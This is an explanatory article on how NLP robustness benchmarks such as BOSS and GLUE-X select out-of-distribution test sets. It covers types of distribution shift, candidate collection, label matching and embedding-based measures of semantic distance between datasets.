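# Choosing Shifted Test Sets for NLP Robustness Suites by Semantic Distance and Difficulty

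## What a shifted test set is and why its choice matters

A robustness suite is a collection of datasets used to test whether a language model that learned a task from one kind of text can still do it on another kind. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs for handling human language, usually assemble these suites from existing datasets, so they have to choose which to include. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) built a suite called BOSS from datasets that differed in meaning from the training data and that a trained model did badly on. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used well-known datasets whose labels matched those of an older benchmark, GLUE. The choice matters because the same model can seem robust on one dataset and do no better than chance on another.

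### In-distribution and shifted testing

A language model first learns from a large body of general text. Researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task by continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset, the training set. For sentiment analysis, the training set might hold Amazon product reviews labelled positive, negative or neutral. The researchers hold back some of the reviews and score the model on those. If they choose the held-back reviews at random, these reviews come from the same distribution as the training set, and the model's score on them is the in-distribution score.

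Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that random splits of this kind were the normal test for decades. Scores on GLUE rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to more than 90 within a year. But a high in-distribution score does not guarantee a good result on other text, so researchers use a shifted test set, which poses the same task with data from a different distribution. Such data is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model from 2020, on Amazon reviews, it labelled 90.94% of held-back reviews correctly, but only 49.90% of tweets from a dataset called SemEval. They had balanced the three labels among the tweets, so random guessing would have scored about 33%.

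That 41-point gap is hard to interpret. Tweets are shorter than reviews and cover different subjects, and the labels may not mean quite the same thing. In BOSS, a "neutral" Amazon review is one with three stars, which often mixes praise and complaint, while a neutral tweet may contain no opinion at all.

### Three ways in which datasets differ

Statisticians treat a labelled dataset as a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), where x is a text and y its label. The distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), the probability of the text times the probability of the label given the text.

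Two datasets can differ only in their texts. A model might be trained on movie reviews and tested on restaurant reviews, where much of the vocabulary is new but praise still counts as positive. This is usually called covariate shift, where p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not.

Labels can also become more or less common while the texts within each label stay the same, so that p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a disease whose prevalence changes while its symptoms do not. Label proportions can differ considerably between real datasets for the same task. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reported that 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, are paraphrases, compared with 37% in QQP, another paraphrase dataset. A program that always answered "paraphrase" would therefore have 68% accuracy on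 MRPC and 37% on QQP.

The remaining kind of shift is a change in the labelling rule, p(y | x). Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative in a software review but positive in a mascara review.

These changes are easier to separate in theory than in data. Suppose "not bad" appears in 10% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, a review containing the phrase is positive with probability 2/3. If only one review in five is positive, the probability becomes (0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1/3. The best guess for a model that relies on the phrase changes from positive to negative, even though people write and label reviews as before. Yuan and colleagues discarded surplus examples to balance the labels in much of their sentiment and toxicity data. They said they did this because imbalance harms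 model performance, but balancing also limits this effect.

The term "label shift" can mislead because papers define it differently. Hupkes and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues after them, use it for a changed labelling rule, which others call concept shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses it for a change in label frequency.

For a robustness suite, a changed labelling rule is mostly a nuisance. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same text has contradictory labels in the training and test sets, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. Yet moving to a new text source can change the rule by accident. In their review of 449 papers, they classed such cases as changes in the texts unless they had reason to do otherwise. They also needed a category, "assumed shift", for studies in which researchers assumed that the training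 and test data differed but never checked.

There is also no agreement on how large the difference has to be. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) first defines the term so that any difference between the training and test distributions is enough, a condition that two separately collected datasets will nearly always meet. It then reserves the term for documents from a "significantly different" distribution, and later applies it to a model that does significantly worse on those documents. Distance between texts and loss of accuracy are different quantities, and a dataset can have one without the other. The survey acknowledges that the field lacks a standard definition. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to how hard it is to model the natural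 distribution of language.

### The tasks and their datasets

BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training set and three shifted test sets.

| Task | What the model has to do | Training set | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Label a text positive, negative or neutral | Amazon (reviews from 29 product categories) | DynaSent (adversarial sentences), SemEval (tweets), SST (movie-review sentences) |
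| Toxicity detection | Label a text toxic or benign | Civil Comments (public online comments) | AdvCivil (altered Civil Comments texts), Implicit Hate (tweets), ToxiGen (GPT-3 output about 13 minority groups) |
| Natural language inference | Decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | MNLI (ten genres of written and spoken English) | ANLI (adversarial hypotheses), ContractNLI (contracts), WANLI (GPT-3 output based on MNLI) |
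| Named entity recognition | Mark the names of people, places, organisations and so on | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | CoNLL (Reuters news), E-NER (legal text), WNUT (social media and forums) |
| Extractive question answering | Find the answer to a question within a passage | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | AdversarialQA (adversarial questions on SQuAD passages), NewsQA (CNN articles), SearchQA (quiz questions with Google results) |

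DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdversarialQA are adversarially collected sets, whose makers wrote, altered or kept examples because they fooled a model.

GLUE-X uses eight of GLUE's nine tasks. Its makers left out WNLI, a set of pronoun puzzles, for lack of suitable data.

| GLUE dataset | What the model has to do | Text source |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Label a sentence positive or negative | Movie reviews |
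| CoLA | Decide whether a sentence is grammatical English | Books and articles on linguistics |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are in meaning | Headlines, captions, inference data |
| MNLI | Natural language inference, as in BOSS | Ten genres |
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | Wikipedia |
| RTE | Decide whether one text entails another, yes or no | News and Wikipedia |
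| MRPC | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | Online news |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | The website Quora |

SST-2 is the two-label version of SST. BOSS uses a three-label version, so scores on the two are not interchangeable.

### Earlier practice

The best-known attempt before these suites was *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which obtained shifts from seven datasets in two ways. The first was to split datasets using their descriptive metadata. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp restaurant reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese food, Amazon reviews into five kinds of clothing and two of entertainment, and a set of news passages into CNN and Daily Mail. From MNLI they took telephone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters. The second was to pair similar datasets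 with separate origins, training on each and testing on the other. The main pair was SST-2, which contains terse sentences by professional critics, and IMDb, which contains long reviews by ordinary viewers.

Both methods correspond to what Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, call natural domain shift, which arises between genres or between sub-populations within a genre. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred it because they wanted realistic shifts and held that adversarial examples often have little to do with real-world performance.

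Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pretrained Transformers, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were already moderately robust, though their results are now of historical interest. A BERT model trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On a sentence-similarity test, an LSTM, an older type of network, lost more than 35% when the text changed from image captions to another set of captions, while the newer RoBERTa improved slightly.

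Another possible explanation is that the shifts were small. BERT scored higher on letters than on telephone calls, which suggests that letters may be easier. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test set. However, the change of text in the caption result greatly reduced the LSTM's accuracy but did not hurt RoBERTa's, so a small loss of accuracy does not by itself prove that two datasets are alike.

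### What BOSS's makers objected to

Yuan and colleagues argued that the shifts had been too small. They listed 25 earlier works and complained that researchers had picked datasets by habit and popularity. Their list supports this for sentiment analysis, where seven of the nine studies used SST together with IMDb or edited versions of it, and only three included tweets.

One complaint was that the paired datasets were too alike. On BOSS's similarity score, where identical datasets get 100, SST and IMDb score 84.62, the third highest of the 21 pairs among the seven sentiment datasets that Yuan and colleagues considered. They argued that testing across such a pair is close to in-distribution testing. But the score leaves out some differences, such as length, since IMDb reviews are on average about twelve times as long as SST texts. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that models with nearly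 equal accuracy on IMDb differed visibly on SST-2, so the pair did reveal differences between the models of 2020.

The other complaint was that models lost too little accuracy, which could lead researchers to overestimate robustness. Yuan and colleagues' main example was the Amazon-trained T5-large, which scored 92.69% on IMDb, higher than on Amazon itself. But IMDb has only two labels, so there are no neutral reviews for the model to get wrong, which weakens this evidence. Yelp is a better example because it has the same three labels as their Amazon data, also derived from one-, three- and five-star ratings. The model scored 89.25% there, a loss of 1.69 points. It scored 47.38% on DynaSent, so a researcher who used only one of these two test sets would have called the model robust if they chose Yelp and a failure if they chose DynaSent.

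A shifted test set can be semantically distant from the training set and still be easy for the model. IMDb is one example, with a similarity score of just 36.67 to the Amazon training set. BOSS therefore needed separate criteria for distance and difficulty.

### Why the choice still matters

More recent work has strengthened the case that a model's measured robustness depends on the test set. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, noted that most studies still relied on a single shifted set per task. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from an inference dataset and tested them on seven other datasets. After training on SNLI, whose premises are image captions, OPT 30B reached 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%. PAWS consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words and was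 designed to test paraphrase detection, so a different labelling rule may explain part of the drop.

The ranking of models is just as unstable, so the choice of test set can change which model someone would pick. OPT 30B beat OLMo2 32B by 76.8% to 60.7% on SciTail, a set of science questions recast as inference problems, but lost by 49.7% to 69.6% on PAWS.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether good results on different shifted sets tend to occur together. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. For each shifted set, they fitted a curve that predicted the shifted score from the in-distribution score, then measured how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. They correlated these differences for each pair of sets and found no overall pattern. Two sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The experiments covered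 only natural language inference, with little training data, but they don't support using one well-chosen set in place of the rest.

Boglioni and colleagues recommend using several shifted sets, which many researchers now do. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) describes models trained on SST-2 and tested on tweets, customer reviews, Yelp and financial news. Using more sets makes a verdict less dependent on any single dataset, but someone still has to choose them, and averaging over four sets assumes that their scores can sensibly be combined. Researchers therefore need criteria for what makes a set a genuine shift and what makes two shifts comparable.

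## Collecting candidates and matching their labels

Before researchers can measure how far apart two datasets are, they have to choose which datasets to compare and give them a common set of labels. GLUE-X was built almost entirely through these two steps. BOSS started with them and then selected among the remaining candidates by semantic distance and difficulty. In one of its five tasks, however, only three candidates remained for three places, so distance and difficulty did not affect the selection.

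### The training and test sets of GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues kept the training sets of GLUE, which Wang and colleagues had put together without creating any dataset from scratch. Anyone who has already fine-tuned a model on a GLUE task can therefore test it on GLUE-X without training it again. For every GLUE task except WNLI, they took popular datasets from other domains, on condition that the labels were of the same type as those in the training set. The version they published in July 2023 has these pairings:

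| Training set | Task | Shifted test sets (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment analysis | IMDb (50,000), Yelp (598,000), Amazon (4,000,000), Flipkart (205,041) |
| CoLA | Grammatical acceptability | Grammar Test (304,277) |
| STS-B | Similarity of meaning | SICK (9,840) |
| MNLI | Natural language inference | MNLI-mismatched (9,832), SNLI (570,152), SICK (9,840) |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | NewsQA, recast (119,525) |
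| RTE | Entailment, yes or no | SciTail (26,527), HANS (60,000) |
| MRPC | Paraphrase | QQP (404,276), Twitter (16,777) |
| QQP | Paraphrase | MRPC (4,076), Twitter (16,777) |

The 16 pairings average two per training set, but CoLA, STS-B and QNLI have only one each, so a model's measured robustness on those tasks depends on a single dataset.

The sizes are for whole datasets, including the parts that other researchers use for training. For example, SNLI has 570,152 examples, but Yuan and colleagues, who considered it for BOSS, tested on only the 9,824 pairs in its test portion. Yelp and Amazon also come in different versions. GLUE-X uses two labels to match SST-2, whereas Yuan and colleagues prepared both datasets with three.

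The number of datasets in GLUE-X is uncertain. Yang and colleagues give 15 in the published paper, 14 in their code repository and 13 in a preprint. The abstract in the conference's online record also has 13. The published paper's table contains 14 different names, and the preprint's table contains 12, in 18 pairings. Yang and colleagues probably counted SICK twice, because it has one set of labels for similarity and another for inference. That would turn 14 into 15 in the published paper and 12 into 13 in the preprint.

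In the preprint, Yang and colleagues also interpreted "the same label types" loosely. They treated RTE, MRPC and QQP as a single task, used each to test models trained on the others, and added HANS as a test for all three. All four datasets have two labels, but the labels in RTE and HANS mark whether one text entails another, while those in MRPC and QQP mark whether two texts mean the same. "A dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "An animal is asleep" but is not a paraphrase of it. A model trained on MRPC should therefore answer "no" to this pair, which would be a mistake under RTE's labels. In the published version, Yang and colleagues separated entailment from paraphrase and added SciTail and a Twitter dataset to fill the gaps.

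### Recasting data to fit GLUE's tasks

Some datasets had to be converted to fit the suite. SICK, like STS-B, rates the similarity of sentence pairs, and the ratings can be fractions. Yang and colleagues rounded SICK's ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 4 to create a five-class task that resembled the suite's classification tasks. Rounding discards information unevenly, since it puts ratings of 2.6 and 3.4 in the same class but 3.4 and 3.6 in different ones.

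In NewsQA, a model originally had to find the answer to a question within a CNN article, whereas in QNLI it only has to decide whether a given sentence contains the answer. GLUE created QNLI by converting SQuAD, and Yang and colleagues converted NewsQA the same way. This gives the two datasets a common format but removes one difference between them. NewsQA's passages are about four times as long as SQuAD's, but a model that sees one sentence at a time never has to search the longer text. BOSS uses NewsQA in its original form, so its test and Yang and colleagues' measure different skills on the same articles.

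MRPC and QQP needed no conversion, and each serves as a test for models trained on the other. QQP is about a hundred times larger, with hundreds of thousands of question pairs to MRPC's few thousand pairs of news sentences. If a model trained on MRPC loses more accuracy on QQP than a model trained on QQP loses on MRPC, the smaller training set may be the reason.

For CoLA, Yang and colleagues built a new dataset, the Grammar Test, from multiple-choice fill-in-the-gap questions in high-school English exams on an education website. Filling the gap with the correct option gave an example of acceptable English, and filling it with a wrong option gave an unacceptable one. English teachers had supplied the answers. The dataset has 304,277 examples.

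This conversion probably changes the labelling rule. CoLA's sentences come from linguists, who use them to show what English grammar allows, whereas an exam option can be wrong for reasons other than grammar. In "I was tired, ___ I went to bed", the option "but" produces a grammatical sentence with odd logic, which the conversion would label unacceptable. Yang and colleagues give "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't." as an example of an unacceptable text, but its fault is arguably the contradiction between "yes" and "isn't". Models did worse on the Grammar Test than on any other task in GLUE-X, and so did the people Yang and colleagues hired for comparison, although GLUE scores CoLA on a different scale from the other tasks. People may have scored low because the exams and CoLA apply different standards, or because the exam items are hard.

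### Near and distant shifts in one suite

The same-label condition doesn't specify how different a test set should be, and GLUE-X contains both extremes. Five of MNLI's ten genres are in its training set, and MNLI-mismatched comes from the other five. The same project collected both parts with the same instructions, so they differ in little besides genre. Yuan and colleagues left MNLI-mismatched out of BOSS because they considered it too similar to the matched part.

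HANS is far from ordinary text. It uses sentences generated from templates to catch models that infer entailment from shared words. For example, "The judge near the actor slept" contains all of "The actor slept" but does not entail it. A model that relies on word overlap gets such pairs wrong however well it handles new topics or genres. Yang and colleagues distinguished GLUE-X from adversarial challenge sets, which they said concern robustness and stability more than generalisation. HANS fits that distinction badly because its purpose is to expose a particular weakness. However, its examples were not selected by whether a model failed on them, so it is not an adversarially collected set like ANLI.

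Yang and colleagues measured the distance and word overlap between training and test sets, but they used the results to describe pairings they had already made. Performance drops on MNLI-mismatched and HANS therefore both count as out-of-distribution results, even though the first concerns new genres and the second a shortcut that models use.

### How BOSS's makers found their candidates

Yuan and colleagues searched for candidate sentiment analysis datasets on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to datasets and code; Kaggle, which hosts datasets and competitions; and the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers. They then excluded datasets from before the 2010s because they believed pretrained models had largely solved them. Seven remained: Amazon, DSC, DynaSent, IMDb, SemEval, SST and Yelp.

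The date rule is a crude difficulty criterion, applied without running a model. IMDb, which dates from 2011, passed it even though it turned out to be easier for the Amazon-trained model than Amazon itself. The rule also did not extend to the other tasks. The final suite includes CoNLL, a named entity recognition dataset from 2003.

They adapted the search to each task. For toxicity detection, they repeated the sentiment procedure but found no adversarial dataset. They wanted one for each language-understanding task, so they made AdvCivil by adding typos and distracting sentences to comments from Civil Comments, the dataset they had chosen for training. Three annotators then removed examples that no longer made sense or no longer matched their label, which left 823. For natural language inference, they searched Papers with Code. For named entity recognition, they relaxed the label matching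 to accept datasets whose entity types partly overlapped, because datasets rarely mark the same types.

### Choosing a training set

The first selection principle in Yuan and colleagues' code repository is that the training set should give a model enough knowledge to do the task. Otherwise, a model might score low on a shifted test set only because it never learned the task properly. In practice, they looked for a large dataset with varied texts. They set no minimum size and no measure of variety, so they had to weigh size against variety in each case.

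Toxicity detection was the simplest task. Civil Comments was the only candidate with more than 10,000 examples of each label, and it covers six subtypes of toxicity and 24 targeted identities.

For natural language inference, Yuan and colleagues ruled out BioNLI and DocNLI because these have two labels and the other candidates have three, so a model trained on them could not learn to tell "neutral" from "contradiction". CB, with about 300 examples, and ContractNLI, with 7,191 for training, were too small. ANLI and WANLI seemed too specialised, since they consist mainly of challenging examples. Of the remaining two, SNLI is larger than MNLI, with 549,361 training examples to 392,662, but its texts are all based on image captions, so they preferred MNLI, which covers ten genres.

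The choice of dataset for question answering rests on a doubtful classification. Yuan and colleagues assumed that Wikipedia offers the broadest knowledge, so they considered only datasets based on it and chose the largest, SQuAD, with 87,599 training examples. They listed the source of NaturalQuestions as Google search because its questions are real search queries, but its passages come from Wikipedia, and it has 104,071 training examples. If they had classified datasets by their passages, which they later compared for semantic similarity, their own rule would have selected NaturalQuestions. All the distances and accuracy losses for the task would have been different.

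Once they had a training set, they excluded candidates that came from the same text source. The table shows how many candidates were left to judge by distance and difficulty.

| Task | Candidates | Training set | Others from the same source | Left for three places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 7 | Amazon | DSC | 5 |
| Toxicity detection | 8 | Civil Comments | None | 7 |
| Natural language inference | 8 | MNLI | None | 7 |
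| Named entity recognition | 5 | Few-NERD | CrossNER | 3 |
| Extractive question answering | 8 | SQuAD | HotpotQA, TriviaQA | 5 |

Of 36 candidates, 27 remained for the suite's 15 places. In named entity recognition, Yuan and colleagues excluded CrossNER because it comes from Wikipedia, like Few-NERD, and put the other three candidates in the suite. They measured the similarity and difficulty of these three, but the measurements could have changed the selection only if the team had been willing to accept fewer than three test sets or to search again.

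Yuan and colleagues also avoided having two shifted test sets from the same source. Three of the toxicity candidates are collections of tweets, for example, so at most one could stay. The rule depends on what counts as a source. AdversarialQA and AdvCivil reuse texts from their training sets, but Yuan and colleagues listed the source of both as "adversarial", so the rule did not remove them.

### Converting labels in BOSS

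Evaluating one model on every test set requires a common set of labels, but creating it can alter the shift. The sentiment data are the clearest example. Amazon's product categories differed greatly in size, so Yuan and colleagues cut the large ones to 20,000 reviews each to keep them from dominating the small ones. They removed reviews with two or four stars, which left one star rating for each of the three labels. After setting aside a tenth of the data for testing, they sampled 10,000 training reviews for each label. They had wanted a large training set, but the resulting 30,000 reviews only matched the number they took from Yelp, so Amazon's advantage over Yelp was its range of products.

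They treated Yelp the same way. SST's sentences have scores between 0 and 1, so they divided this range into five equal bands and removed the sentences in the second and fourth. All three datasets therefore lost their mildly positive and mildly negative texts. SemEval's tweets already had three labels, and those with mild opinions were kept.

The closest equivalent to a mildly pleased tweet would be a four-star review, but the Amazon training data contains none. Some of the Amazon-trained model's 41-point loss on SemEval may therefore come from borderline cases, which the conversion removed from the reviews but not from the tweets. Researchers could check this by restoring the two- and four-star reviews to the Amazon test data and measuring how far the in-distribution score falls.

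The toxic label does not mean quite the same thing in each dataset. In Civil Comments, a text counts as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5. Implicit Hate sorts tweets into implicit hate, explicit hate and no hate, and Yuan and colleagues merged the first two as toxic. A crude insult that expresses no hatred of a group could therefore be toxic in Civil Comments and benign in Implicit Hate. By contrast, in HSOL, a candidate that did not make the final suite, they counted tweets labelled offensive but not hateful as toxic.

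Cleaning the text can also reduce a shift. In the toxicity data, Yuan and colleagues deleted user names, emoji, hashtags and web addresses, which removed much of what makes a tweet look different from a comment on a news site. They did not do this to the sentiment tweets, so "Twitter" is a somewhat larger change of style in the BOSS sentiment task than in the toxicity task.

Named entity recognition needed the most mapping. Yuan and colleagues reduced CrossNER's 39 entity types to seven of Few-NERD's eight. Most decisions were easy, such as treating politicians and scientists as people. Others could have gone either way, such as treating songs and books as art but albums and academic journals as products. For the experiments that measured difficulty, they reduced every dataset to CoNLL's four types by merging buildings, art, products and events into "miscellaneous". They used Few-NERD's eight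 types for the rest of their work, so they measured difficulty on a simpler task than the one in the finished suite.

### Popularity as a criterion

Yuan and colleagues criticised earlier work, including GLUE-X, for choosing datasets by popularity. This seems accurate for GLUE-X, since Yang and colleagues described their own choices as "popular datasets". Their procedure had no step for excluding datasets that were too similar to the training data or too easy. Three of GLUE-X's four sentiment sets contain product or business reviews, and the fourth contains movie reviews, like SST-2. None contains tweets or news articles.

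Popularity has an advantage as a criterion for choosing datasets because it does not depend on how a particular model performs. A 20-point loss on a dataset chosen for its popularity is more informative than the same loss on one chosen because a similar model had lost 20 points on it, since the second choice partly determines the result in advance. Popular datasets also have years of published scores, and researchers have had time to find faults in their labels. Popularity also affects which datasets BOSS includes. MNLI, SQuAD, SST and CoNLL are among the best-known datasets in the field, and a search of well-known websites tends to find well-known datasets.

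GLUE-X's other advantage is its shared training sets, but some of them are small. RTE has fewer than 3,000 examples and MRPC about 4,000, while Yuan and colleagues rejected ContractNLI for training even though it had more than 7,000. By their standard, a model trained on RTE or MRPC may not learn the task well enough for its failures on other datasets to be good evidence about its robustness.

The strongest argument for BOSS's procedure is that its makers published more of it than Yang and colleagues did of theirs. They listed the candidates they rejected, gave similarity scores and test results for them, described the label mappings and released scripts for rebuilding the selection. A reader can use these records to dispute a choice, as with NaturalQuestions above. Yang and colleagues listed only the datasets they used, so readers can't tell which others had matching labels, or why Yelp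 and Amazon were preferable to a set of tweets.

### What a suite's makers should record

BOSS's records still have gaps. Yuan and colleagues named the seven sentiment datasets that passed the date rule, but not those it removed. For toxicity detection, they named six candidates in their description of the search and then compared eight. One of the two additions was AdvCivil, which they made after the search, but they didn't explain the other, AbuseAnalyzer. A suite's makers should keep the full list of datasets they found, with the date and terms of the search, because it may be impossible to repeat the search later. Nobody can repeat BOSS's search of Papers with Code, which closed in 2025.

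Each exclusion needs a reason and a place in the order, because applying the exclusions in a different order can produce a different suite. Choosing SQuAD as the training set ruled out Wikipedia as a source, which removed HotpotQA and TriviaQA from the test pool. Choosing NewsQA would have left both available.

Label mappings are best published as code, with the number of examples before and after each step, because descriptions in prose can be ambiguous. For SST, Yuan and colleagues write that scores from 0 to 0.2 became label 1, "and so on", and then that they dropped labels 1 and 3. Taken literally, this would remove the most negative sentences and the neutral ones, and keep the two mild groups that they meant to discard. They presumably counted from 0 when listing the dropped labels, but a reader has to infer this from the comparison with Amazon's star ratings. The documentation should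 also state which portion of each dataset became the test set and how the text was cleaned.

Later researchers often reuse these decisions without examining them. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), a study of whether rewriting a model's inputs makes it more robust, kept BOSS's training and test sets for sentiment and toxicity. It lists one of the sentiment sets as "SST-5", the usual name for the five-label dataset, although BOSS's version has three labels. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS's protocol in terms of different sources, low semantic similarity and a large loss of performance. Someone who followed that description but started with other candidates or mapped the labels differently could build a very different suite.

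## Measuring semantic distance between datasets

After matching the labels, the makers of a suite have to decide whether a candidate's texts differ enough from those in the training set. Yuan and colleagues reduced each dataset to a single vector and compared the vectors. Yang and colleagues calculated two other measures for GLUE-X, but only to describe test sets they had already chosen. All of these measures ignore the labels, and in experiments, similar measures predicted lost accuracy in some tasks but not in others.

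### BOSS's similarity score

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like the coordinates of a point. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. Yuan and colleagues used an encoder called SimCSE, which comes in two versions. According to *SimCSE* (2021), both start from an existing model, BERT or RoBERTa, and are trained further to move the embeddings of matching texts together and those of other texts apart.

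The unsupervised and supervised versions of SimCSE differ in what counts as a match. Unsupervised SimCSE passes each of a million Wikipedia sentences through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and treats the two results as a match. Supervised SimCSE uses 314,000 examples from the inference datasets MNLI and SNLI. A premise and a hypothesis that it entails are a match, and a premise and a hypothesis that contradicts it are a mismatch.

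Yuan and colleagues encoded every text in a dataset and averaged the embeddings. They then took the cosine of the angle between the averages of two datasets. If f(x) is the embedding of text x, and the datasets have m and n texts, the calculation is:

a = (1/m) Σ f(xᵢ)

b = (1/n) Σ f(yⱼ)

similarity score = 100 × (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score is 100 if the averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

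Two datasets can score 100 even if they share no texts. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates. Dataset A has one text at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), so its average is (0.5, 0.5). Dataset B has two texts, both at (0.7, 0.7), so its average is also (0.7, 0.7). The dot product of the two averages is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. Their lengths are about 0.707 and 0.990, whose product is also 0.7, so the cosine is 1. Similarly, a dataset with equal numbers of film reviews and restaurant reviews might look identical to one about cinemas that serve dinner.

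If every embedding has length 1, the score is 100 times the average similarity between a text in A and a text in B, divided by the square root of the product of the average similarities within A and within B. The division compensates for variety within each dataset. Without it, a dataset of very different texts would seem far from every dataset, including another sample of the same data.

An average is a good summary only if the texts in a dataset cluster around it. *Domain Divergences* (Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) checked this for datasets in three tasks using silhouette coefficients. These compare a text's distance from its own dataset with its distance from the nearest other one. The coefficient is close to 1 for well-separated datasets, around 0 for overlapping ones, and negative if texts tend to lie closer to another dataset than to their own. With cosine distance,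 it was between −0.18 and −0.25 in all three tasks. Most of the other measures gave values slightly below 0. The paper concluded that researchers should not assume that each dataset is a separate domain.

### The two measures in GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares individual texts before averaging the results. For m embeddings x from one dataset and n embeddings y from another, their formula is:

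MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two embeddings are. The first term is the average similarity between two different texts in the first dataset, and the second term is the same average for the second dataset. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a text in one dataset and a text in the other. If both datasets come from the same distribution, texts are on average about as similar across datasets as within them, so the terms roughly cancel.

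The simplest kernel is the linear one, k(x, y) = x · y. The average dot product over all pairs within the first dataset, including each text paired with itself, is ‖a‖². The average is ‖b‖² within the second dataset and a · b across the two. The formula then becomes ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a · b, which is ‖a − b‖², the squared distance between the averages. Yang and colleagues didn't pair texts with themselves, which removes a bias in small samples but makes little difference in large ones. Like BOSS's score, a linear kernel therefore misses any difference between datasets that doesn't change their averages, though it also takes the lengths of those averages into account.

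Other kernels can detect differences between datasets that have the same average. Suppose B's two texts were both at (0.5, 0.5), the average of A. With self-pairs included, MMD² would be 0 with a linear kernel, but 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355 with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²), which falls quickly as two points move apart. The Gaussian result is above 0 because A's texts are spread out and B's are not.

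Yang and colleagues took their embeddings from RoBERTa-base, drew the same number of sentences from each dataset, and averaged the results of several draws. They did not name their kernel, so readers can't tell whether their distances reflect more than differences between the datasets' average embeddings. The choice of kernel has large effects. When Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues tried four kernels on named entity recognition, the correlation between MMD and lost accuracy ranged from 0.22 to 0.50.

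GLUE-X's other measure, the word overlap rate, is meant to capture surface similarity. GLUE-X reports it only in a plot, without a formula, and such a rate can be calculated in several ways. If a training set has 10,000 different words, a test set has 2,000, and they share 1,500, the overlap is 75% of the test set's vocabulary, 15% of the training set's, and 14% of the two combined. A larger test set also tends to share more of the training vocabulary because it contains more words, so samples should be the same size. Even then, word overlap treats "film" and "movie" as unrelated and cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog".

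### Choices behind a single number

A similarity score depends on the encoder. Yuan and colleagues used supervised SimCSE, built on RoBERTa-large, for every task except natural language inference. For that task, they used the unsupervised version because the supervised one had been trained on MNLI and SNLI, two of the candidate datasets. This was sensible, although the unsupervised version was trained on Wikipedia, the main source of ANLI's premises.

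The switch also means that a score of 40 in inference is not equivalent to a score of 40 in sentiment analysis. *CDAE* (2026), a study of how well embeddings withstand text errors, cautions against comparing raw cosines from different encoders because their similarities have different distributions. It therefore adds a ranking test of whether the original sentence is still the nearest neighbour of its altered version. Suite makers could likewise rank the candidates with two or three encoders and check whether the order changes. Yuan and colleagues published scores from only one encoder per task.

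Another decision is which part of the input to encode. For inference, Yuan and colleagues encoded only the premises. ContractNLI differs greatly from MNLI because it applies one fixed set of hypotheses to all its contracts, but a score based on premises cannot reflect this. For question answering, they encoded only the passages. AdversarialQA reuses SQuAD's passages, so its similarity score of 96.29 against SQuAD does not reflect its harder questions. Yuan and colleagues recognised this and kept the dataset despite its high similarity. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) is therefore wrong to describe BOSS as pairing the datasets with the lowest similarity.

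Long texts are also a problem because RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The contracts in ContractNLI average about 1,700 words, and Yuan and colleagues do not mention splitting them. If they did not, the embeddings represent only the opening pages. Repeated texts can also shift an average. Many SQuAD passages come with several questions, so a passage may count once or several times depending on whether the researchers removed duplicates.

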